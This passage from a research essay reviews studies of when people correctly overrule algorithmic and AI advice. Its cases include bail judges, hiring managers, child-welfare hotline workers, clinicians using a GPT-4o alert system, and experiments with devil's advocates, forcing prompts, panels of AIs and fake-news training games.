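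These offices are increasingly too small for their work. The Israeli paper describes a widening gap between the unit's few staff and the amount of material they are supposed to challenge, and a widening gap in technical skill, while the organisation puts more trust in automation. Claver likewise thinks a devil's advocate now needs the skill to review data-driven systems. A red cell that checked an AI advisor would face an extreme form of this problem. If it had time to examine 200 randomly chosen outputs out of 10,000, it would find about ten errors from an advisor that is right 95% of the time, and about two from one that is right 99% of the time. To find many more, its members would need a way to tell which outputs deserve suspicion before challenging them.

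## Records of professionals overruling algorithms

Judges, hiring managers and hotline workers have overruled software thousands of times, usually with no training in dissent. Their employers keep records of the decisions, and unlike the public history of red cells, these records include the ordinary cases.

Records show that professionals don't need much encouragement to disagree with a machine. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reviews research in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the courts, describes judges who followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. It is harder to tell whether people overrule the machine in the right cases, and the results of three large studies differ.

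All three deal with older risk scores and job tests, not language models. These tools output a number, a colour or a one-line recommendation. People may find them easier to overrule than a chatbot, which can support its advice with a well-written argument.

### Why overrides are hard to score

If a judge detains 20 defendants whom the software would have released, nobody can find out how many of them would have committed a crime while awaiting trial, because they were in jail. The overrides could all have been right or all have been false alarms. Employers likewise never see how a rejected applicant would have worked out.

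The judge may also know something the software doesn't use, such as a defendant's threat against a witness. Economists call this private information, even when it is in a file the whole court can read. An override based on it can look like a mistake to a researcher who sees only the software's inputs.

Judges also differ in how much risk they accept. A strict judge will overrule many recommendations to release people even when the judge and the algorithm agree about who is most dangerous, so these overrides reflect a difference in criterion rather than sensitivity.

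### Bail judges and a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or getting arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

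The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill from strictness. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would do as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

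Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to the judges on each shift more or less at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. The records of judges who released nearly everyone therefore show how nearly all defendants behave when released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then did the same for the defendants below each risk score. Without these estimates, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

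The resulting estimate was 90%. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be 45% or 95%. But the people the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, slightly above the estimate for all defendants.

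For 90% of the judges, the bad overrides outweighed the good ones, which does not mean that 90% of the overrides were wrong.

The researchers' measure treated violent crime and missed court dates alike, though judges may have cared more about violent crime. This doesn't explain the result, because 91% of judges still did worse when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Luck doesn't explain it either, since judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases had a correlation of 0.64.

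The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, which is good evidence that human dissent can improve on a machine's advice. When Angelova and colleagues substituted a more sophisticated algorithm, only about 5% of judges beat it. The difference is within the margin of error, but one would expect fewer judges to beat the algorithm as advisors improve.

Judges sometimes follow an algorithm's advice without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Presumably, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice gets less blame if it goes badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova,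 Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before facing re-election, judges also became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference seems to have done little for public safety.

### Managers who hire against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over one with a better rating. The 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have.

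The main measure of success was how long people stayed, because turnover was expensive and the median worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter.

This comparison between managers doesn't show that any particular exception was a mistake, because managers who made many exceptions might have had weak green applicants. The researchers therefore looked at green and yellow applicants who were passed over but hired at the same location in a later month. If the exceptions were wise, these people should have stayed for less time than the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Instead, compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows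 about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

Managers might have made exceptions to get faster workers, even if those workers would leave sooner. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and managers who made more exceptions got no noticeable gain in it. The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because every green applicant said no, although the results held up when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs.

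### A fault in a child-welfare score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county started giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

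The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the inputs, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly off. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study errors that would be unethical to introduce deliberately into real child-abuse cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores that workers should have seen and compare them with the workers' decisions.

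Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones, which is modestly better than chance. These rates imply a sensitivity (d') of at least 0.2, and it wouldn't be much higher unless a large share of the labels were wrong.

Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. If we treat an investigation as an objection to a middling score, these rates give a d' of about 0.8. The findings mostly supported the workers' decisions to investigate. Among the cases they investigated, they offered services in more than half of the underscored ones, compared with 15% of the others.

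"Wrong" here means different from the score the software should have displayed, and that corrected score is itself only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test whether workers did better than a correctly calculated score, which is the test that most of the bail judges failed. A bail judge might have ignored a score that left out half of the defendant's record. The two results are compatible if people can compensate for a broken advisor without being able to improve on a good one.

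There is also no sign that the workers realised the software was faulty. They listened to the call, read the family's records and formed their own view, which often agreed with the true score because both were based on the same facts. Good dissent in this case came from independent judgment and didn't require the workers to suspect the software.

### Independent information and experience

| | Bail judges | Hiring managers | Hotline workers |
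|---|---|---|---|
| What they had besides the advice | A written report | Interviews and résumés | The call and the full records |
| Benchmark | The algorithm at the same release rate | Managers who made fewer exceptions | Cases where the score was right |
| Result | 90% did worse | More exceptions, shorter stays | Followed wrong scores less often |

The hotline workers had the most information independent of the score. Their data system held the correct family history even when the score was calculated without it. The bail judges generally decided from a report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

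Extra information isn't enough, though. Hiring managers had information from interviews that the test lacked, yet they did worse the more they departed from its recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to judge candidates.

Angelova and colleagues used the bail data to study more precisely how private information can help or hurt. They split the judges into a weaker group, who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of everyone else. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendants, so counting objections wouldn't have distinguished them. The researchers then modeled each group's decisions using only facts that the algorithm also had. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they were picking up something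 useful from the rest of the file. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made fewer mistakes by consistently following their usual patterns.

The weaker judges were tougher than the stronger ones on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well, and more lenient towards defendants whose files noted an aggravating factor, which did predict it. After an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate didn't fall. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

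Race can also affect overrides in ways unrelated to private information. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

The evidence on experience is mixed. Years on the job didn't predict which bail judges did well, and former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. But De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the hotline workers had learned to read the raw records before the score existed. They had no later recruits to compare these workers with, so this is a guess, though I find it plausible. People learn little from ten years of decisions without feedback. A rearrested defendant usually comes before a different judge from the one who granted release, and the hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

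Expertise may matter more than seniority alone, judging by a test with stored ear images. When clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* rejected the AI's diagnosis, all three groups were wrong more often than right. Professors' final answers were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents' in 14 of 30 and junior residents' in 8 of 48.

### Clinicians who reject a language model's advice

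Some of the best field data on language models come from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians. The chain built OpenAI's GPT-4o into its medical records system, where the model reads the clinician's notes and displays a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Red means the notes suggest a serious mistake.

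*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this tool in 16 clinics. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 4% neutral, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

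At least 150 of the 232 outright rejections were of sound advice, because the panel rated only 82 alerts as neutral or worse. With so few bad alerts, the break-even rule would favour rejection only if bad advice did far more harm than good advice prevented. Some clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Treatment failures in the trial did not differ significantly between clinicians with and without the tool, so it is unclear how much the unjustified rejections harmed patients.

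The clinicians may still have learned from the alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, found that the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians using the tool. The researchers take this as a sign of better practice, though clinicians could also have learned to write notes that don't trigger red alerts.

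In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report on a review of 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Harmful advice ended up in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%), while clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. Taken at face value, rejecting 42% of the bad advice and 78% of the good gives a d' of about −1, which is worse than guessing.

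The clinicians were probably not drawn to bad advice itself. The researchers checked the most serious cases and found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could follow that advice without changing anything, but following good advice often meant admitting a mistake. Clinicians who stick to their first plan will reject a model's errors that conflict with it, but will accept any error they have already made themselves.

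## Experiments that build a challenge into AI advice

A clinician who has already made the same mistake as the AI sees no conflict and has no reason to object. Designers can supply a reason without training anyone to dissent, by having software present arguments against the advice, ask a question before the user may continue, or display a second AI's answer.

Experiments on these designs are easier to score than the records of judges and hiring managers, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Many of the experiments also report separately how people responded to right and wrong advice. That matters because most built-in challenges, like an assigned advocate's objections, appear in every case, whether the advice is right or wrong.

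### A devil's advocate in the group chat

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the devil's advocate. They reasoned that human advocates often argue without conviction and may worry about being accepted by the group, while a model has no such worries. But the model's dissent was still assigned, since the researchers told it which side to oppose and told participants that it was a devil's advocate.

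In the experiment, 120 groups of up to three people judged whether eight defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions and then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp. They discussed the case by text message and predicted again, and the majority's final prediction counted. Twenty-four groups had no advocate, and the rest had one of four kinds, all run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

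| | Argues against RiskComp | Argues against the group's first majority view |
|---|---|---|
| Posts three short criticisms at the start | 28 groups | 23 groups |
| Replies during the discussion | 28 groups | 17 groups |

Groups whose advocate kept arguing against RiskComp were more accurate than groups with no advocate by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), or roughly six or seven percentage points on a typical case. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 13 points. None of the other three advocates clearly improved accuracy. With four advocates tested, one result this close to the significance threshold could well be luck.

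No advocate significantly reduced groups' reliance on wrong advice. Unexpectedly, groups that saw only the three opening criticisms of RiskComp seemed to accept its correct advice slightly more often (p = 0.062). Perhaps they answered a weak objection and then became more confident in the view it criticized, much as Nemeth's participants strengthened their own position when an assigned advocate argued against it.

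If the gain in accuracy is real, it may reflect better judgment more than a general change in readiness to object. RiskComp was right on about 56% of the cases, so indiscriminately rejecting more of its advice would have gained about as much accuracy as it lost, unless the groups had been accepting nearly all of it.

The researchers had also built a flaw into RiskComp by leaving Black defendants with few prior offences out of its training data. RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of those defendants, but the gain in accuracy came mostly from other defendants. The advocate's instructions included RiskComp's prediction but nothing about its training, so they didn't indicate which predictions were most likely to be wrong.

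Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5. They also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. Confidence fell while accuracy rose, the reverse of rationalised deference. This is also a practical problem, because people may switch off a feature that makes them feel they are doing badly. Some groups stopped listening when the advocate repeated itself, and one member suggested they "let the devil dance by its own".

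### An advocate that attacks the user's answer

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested challenges directed at the user. The researchers asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants answered alone, then got help from an AI and answered again. People working alone in a pilot study had been about 80% accurate. The AI was right on 90% of the items for some participants and 65% for others, and the researchers told participants which figure applied to their AI.

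The AI had one of three roles. As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted the evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely without choosing between them. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words that counted against the participant's answer and suggested another category, even when its prediction matched that answer.

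When the AI was 90% accurate, people answered most accurately with it as a recommender. When it was 65% accurate, they answered most accurately with it as an analyser, although only the analyser's lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduced overreliance and increased underreliance at both levels of accuracy, which is the pattern a lower criterion would produce.

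The evidence on overreliance is limited for the more accurate AI because it was wrong on only two of the 20 items. People with the devil's advocate never saw the AI's own prediction, so for them "underreliance" means getting an item wrong when the hidden prediction was right.

The experiment still suggests a way to correct shared mistakes. When the participant and the 65% AI had both chosen the wrong category, people were more likely to end up with the right answer if they had the analyser or the devil's advocate, though the samples were too small for the researchers to test this. The pattern makes sense because a recommender that has made the user's mistake can only confirm it, whereas an advocate that attacks the user's answer at least gives them a reason to think again.

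Both experiments used AI that is now outdated. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the AI in the news experiment could only highlight words. A current model would write much better objections, but it would also write better objections to right answers, so users wouldn't necessarily become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An AI can also raise doubts without taking a side. Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when the AI phrased its explanation as a question.

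### Prompts that make people stop and think

Medicine and aviation used checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt snap judgments long before these methods were applied to AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing prompts for AI advice, such as making people answer before seeing the AI's recommendation or wait to see it. People followed wrong advice less often with these prompts than with ordinary AI explanations, but they most disliked the prompts that worked best. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off as a central challenge for designers.

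Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both underreliance and overreliance. Each of the 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone first, then again after reading advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

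One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer containing a request to verify it. A third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. For the last group, the researchers left out the final answer, so people had to work out which answer the argument supported.

Bo and colleagues report how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice after initially disagreeing with the AI. They don't report d' or c, but both can be calculated from those rates.

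| Logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting uncertain words mostly lowered people's criterion for rejecting advice. They rejected 18 percentage points more of the wrong advice, but also 14 points more of the right advice. Leaving out the answer lowered the criterion almost as much. It also seemed to make people somewhat better at telling wrong advice from right, but that gain in sensitivity could be chance.

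Surprisingly, people who saw the disclaimer did better with both kinds of advice, even though it was identical on every answer and added no information about the question. It may have prompted them to check the argument against the question, and they may have been able to do so. But the result is based on only two logic questions, and its p-value of 0.04 is not corrected for multiple comparisons.

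It also didn't carry over to the jars. If moving more than halfway towards the AI's figure counts as accepting it, d' was 0.56 with plain advice and 0.57 with the disclaimer. When the AI left out the answer and people had to finish the calculation themselves, they didn't distinguish helpful from unhelpful advice, accepting 45% of each (a d' of zero). Perhaps many people judged that the sum wasn't worth doing, whatever the quality of the advice.

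Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people decided wrongly about whether to follow the AI than when they decided rightly. This isn't quite rationalised deference, because the wrong decisions included rejecting good advice and the pattern appeared across all groups combined, including the one that faced no challenge. The disclaimer was the only design where people who followed the AI gained less confidence when its advice was wrong than when it was right.

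### Asking about assumptions or asking "what if"

AI tools increasingly show a plan before they carry out a long task, which lets users check it early. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it through to the draft. For example, the plan for tidying up a city council's minutes was missing an essential step.

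After a first look, one group of participants had to pick a step and say what the AI assumed there. A second had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both prompts, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error or, where there was none, accepted the work.

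According to the paper's abstract, asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered that prompt missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" prompt (p = 0.008) but not significantly fewer than people who had no prompt. The "what if" group missed the most errors, so part of the gap between the two prompted groups may be because the "what if" prompt made people miss more errors.

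One result in the paper appears to contradict its abstract. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between tasks, the assumptions prompt appeared to make people's feedback much less accurate. The estimated accuracy was 33% with the prompt and 52% with no prompt, and the odds of giving accurate feedback were only 0.45 times as high with the prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues call the model consistent with the raw results, but it ranks the four groups in the opposite order. It also estimates that people were more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw results show they were less accurate. The model may have been predicting inaccurate feedback, which would explain both reversals and mean that the assumptions prompt looks helpful, but this is a guess that the paper doesn't confirm. As published, the study supports preferring the assumptions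 prompt to "what if", but it doesn't show that either is better than no prompt.

Even the comparison between the two prompts may provide little evidence about kinds of thinking. GPT-4o wrote assumptions for people to choose from at each step of each plan, whereas the "what if" questions followed a template. People in the assumptions group therefore read extra material about the plan, which could have pointed them towards the error.

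In separate interviews, a participant who wasn't sure how to start checking a draft found that the assumptions prompt led to a concrete criticism, that the AI appeared to rely on information that wasn't in the source material. A lawyer could use the same prompt to check a brief full of unfamiliar citations.

Participants were poor judges of what worked. In the main experiment, they rated the combination of the two prompts as more helpful than either one alone, although answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

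### Second opinions and panels of AIs

Another way to challenge AI advice is to show people that a different advisor disagrees with it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. People seem to have treated the disagreement as a reason for general caution.

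Disagreement among advisors can be much more informative than that. Suppose three advisors each answer a two-choice question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time. When one dissents, the majority is right only 70% of the time. An overseer who trusts unanimous panels and checks split ones will therefore catch more errors without doubting every answer. But if the three advisors always make the same mistakes, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time, so their agreement won't help the overseer decide which answers to check.

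In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from AIs that were each 70% accurate. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They did better with small panels of AIs than with a single AI, but larger panels did not help further. Unanimous panels encouraged overreliance, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. When the AIs disagreed widely, people became confused and relied on them less appropriately.

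The AIs had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, making a unanimous panel less reliable than three independent advisors who agreed. People who followed the panel too readily made an understandable mistake, because they couldn't tell from three matching answers how independent the AIs were. An organisation could easily create the same false reassurance by buying three AI products built on one underlying model.

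### Challenging people only when they trust the AI

Designers can also choose when to challenge the AI's advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) showed people an explanation supporting the advice when their trust in it was low, and one arguing against it when their trust was high. They found less inappropriate reliance and better accuracy in tests with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses.

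A steadier criterion could explain why this timing would help, even though high trust doesn't make the advice any more likely to be wrong. Suppose an overseer with a d' of 1 spends half their time too trusting, with c = 1, and half too suspicious, with c = −1. Over all their decisions, they would reject 62% of the wrong advice and 38% of the right advice, for a measured d' of only 0.6. If well-timed explanations kept c at 0 throughout, they would reject 69% and 31%, and the measured d' would rise to 1, even though the overseer would be no better at telling right advice from wrong in any single case.

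### Two assessments of a used car

Mishra and colleagues tested whether conflict inside an AI system helps people catch its errors. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices in German listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the right answers in advance. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

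The researchers had asked the model about each car three times: once with only photographs, once with only specifications such as mileage and age, and once with both. Every participant saw the verdict from the combined request. Half also saw the photo-only and specification-only assessments, which agreed on half the listings and conflicted on the rest. Some participants in each half got written explanations as well.

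The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the components agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the verdict was right. The researchers expected the component assessments to help most when they conflicted, because people would otherwise not know there was anything to question.

Mishra and colleagues report the acceptance and rejection rates in the next table, but not d' or c. The last two columns give d' and c, calculated from those pooled rates without accounting for differences between participants or cars.

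| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars, components hidden | 69.8% | 41.9% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| All cars, components shown | 74.7% | 35.8% | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Components agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Components agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Components conflicted, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Components conflicted, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.42 | 0.30 |

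Showing people the component assessments barely changed their sensitivity (how well they told wrong verdicts from right ones) but raised their criterion, so they rejected verdicts less readily. The assessments made no difference for cars where the components conflicted. Where the components agreed, seeing the assessments cut the share of wrong verdicts that people rejected from three-eighths to a quarter.

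People may have ignored the conflicts because nobody had told them what a conflict meant. Each written explanation covered only its own assessment, so none addressed why the two differed. The photograph assessments also tended to call prices reasonable, which may have made a clash with the specifications look unimportant. The researchers didn't record whether people looked at the component assessments on each car, so some may have missed the conflicts.

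People rejected more wrong verdicts when the components conflicted, even when they couldn't see the conflict. Something about those cars may have made the errors easier to spot. The comparison used only eight wrongly judged cars of each type, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Participants treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation without being given any reason to, even though both came from the same model. They got no feedback, so they couldn't learn whether conflict predicted errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would ignore conflict in a system where it did predict them.

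### How accuracy can rise without better detection

Participants who saw the component assessments were right 65% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but a company that measured only accuracy might well take it as a sign that the display helps people think.

If 750 of 1,000 pieces of advice are right and 250 are wrong, then at the rates in the table, people who see the component assessments accept about 37 more of the right ones and about 15 more of the wrong ones. They therefore make about 22 fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the AI's errors.

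The gain comes from the AI being right more often than not. With these changes in behaviour, accuracy rises whenever the AI is right more than about 55% of the time, and it rises more as the AI improves. With a 95% accurate advisor, people would accept about 47 more right answers and only three more wrong ones. The display would appear twice as effective, even though it made people less likely to catch any given error.

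By the break-even rule, the extra acceptance of the 75% accurate AI's advice does more harm than good if a missed error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every AI verdict. The best group, which saw both the component assessments and the explanations, was right 67% of the time. An interface can therefore raise people's accuracy towards 75% just by making the AI more persuasive.

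Written explanations had a similar effect. People who saw them accepted 74.6% of right advice, compared with 69.9% for people who didn't, and rejected 37.7% of wrong advice, compared with 40.0%. By the same calculation, their d' was 0.35, compared with 0.27 without explanations. This looks slightly better than the result for component assessments, but the researchers found no significant evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently.

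### Sensitivity or readiness to object

| Design | What changed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate that keeps arguing against the AI | Accuracy rose, but neither kind of reliance clearly changed | Possibly sensitivity |
| Advocate that attacks the user's answer | Less overreliance, more underreliance | Readiness to object rose |
| Disclaimer | d' rose on logic questions but not on jars | Sensitivity on one task |
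| Highlighted uncertain words | More rejection of right and wrong advice on logic questions | Readiness to object rose |
| Question about assumptions | Fewer missed errors than with "what if", but no clear gain over no prompt | Unclear |
| Disagreeing second opinion | Less reliance on right and wrong advice | Readiness to object rose |
| Component assessments | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Readiness to object fell |

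The evidence for better sensitivity comes from two results with p-values just under 0.05, each found among several comparisons. The evidence for changes in readiness is more consistent, with increases in some cases and decreases in others. Designers can't assume that a challenge will make people more critical, because GPT-5.1's second look at a car made them less critical.

Designs that add doubt to every case are unlikely to improve sensitivity unless the user can find the error once prompted to look. The disclaimer may have helped with law school logic questions because, unlike a photograph of a jar or a defendant's profile, they contain everything needed to check the answer.

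When users can't find an error by themselves, the interface has to add evidence about the particular case. Mishra and colleagues mention an earlier study in which inconsistencies within an AI explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. They also mention interfaces that helped people tell good advice from bad by showing how likely each answer was to be correct. Ma and colleagues suggest having the AI recommend an answer when its confidence is high and lay out the evidence without a recommendation when its confidence is low. This would reserve the extra scrutiny for doubtful cases, but it would miss any error that the AI makes with confidence.

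## Training in suspicion and speaking up outside AI

An interface can challenge people only while they use it, but training should give them a lasting skill. Psychologists and corporate security teams have tried to train tens of thousands of people to distrust fake news and fraudulent emails. Both tasks resemble oversight because most of what people see is genuine, the fakes imitate it, and the researchers know which items are fake.

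### A game about spreading fake news

*Bad News* is a free browser game in which players spend about 15 minutes building a fake-news empire. They gain followers by impersonating people, stirring up emotions, dividing audiences, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Its designers compare it to a vaccine because they expect people who have practiced with weakened examples of manipulation to resist real manipulation.

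In the early studies of *Bad News*, players rated the reliability of social media posts before and after the game, and trusted the false posts less afterwards. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) points out that this would also happen if the game made people distrust everything. It reanalyses five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using the ratings of true posts as well.

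The reanalysis measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a random true post as more reliable than a random false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a d' of 1 corresponds to about 0.76. In one experiment, 96 people played *Bad News* and 102 played Tetris. The *Bad News* players' score rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, and the Tetris players' rose from 0.70 to 0.71. But the *Bad News* players came to trust both true and false posts less. The original analysis covered only the 18 false posts, not the three true ones, so the drop in trust looked like a success.

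The largest of the five studies, with 13,564 players, did find a small gain, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of true posts. The two true posts reported that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. Players rated these 6.1 out of 7 on average even before the game. Players who remember the news coverage will not doubt such posts even if the game has made them more suspicious, so a general rise in suspicion lowers only the ratings of false posts. A test of AI oversight would have the same flaw if its right answers were all common knowledge.

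A *Go Viral!* experiment also found an improvement, from 0.86 to 0.89, but the control group improved from 0.84 to 0.86 without playing.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. The 353 participants rated 24 false posts and eight true ones. After they played *Bad News*, their belief in the false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in the true ones by 0.51. In one team's replication, the game reduced belief in false posts slightly more than belief in true ones (p = 0.04). Across all four, the results were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on how well participants told false posts from true ones as if it had one.

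The most impressive result in the game's favour came from India, where the discrimination of 1,002 participants improved by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone rated the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination. Their study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but not a much smaller one.

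### Telling players when they are wrong

Players who finish the game *Bad News* don't find out whether they can now spot false posts. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving players that feedback. In their first experiment, 191 people played the game and then rated 12 new posts, three of them true. Half, chosen at random, also had to say which manipulation technique each post used, if any, and then learned whether the post was false and whether they had rated it correctly.

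A week later, everyone rated a different set of posts without feedback. Compared with people who had only played the game, the feedback group's trust in false posts had fallen by an extra 0.56 standard deviations, and their trust in true posts had risen by an extra 1.03.

Some of this gain may come from how people used the rating scale. The exercise gave praise only for answers near the ends of the scale, so people could have learned to rate false posts 1 instead of 2 and true posts 7 instead of 6. That would widen the gap between the two averages without making anyone better at telling true posts from false ones. In a second experiment, Leder and colleagues therefore included a version that told people only whether they were right or wrong, and feedback still helped.

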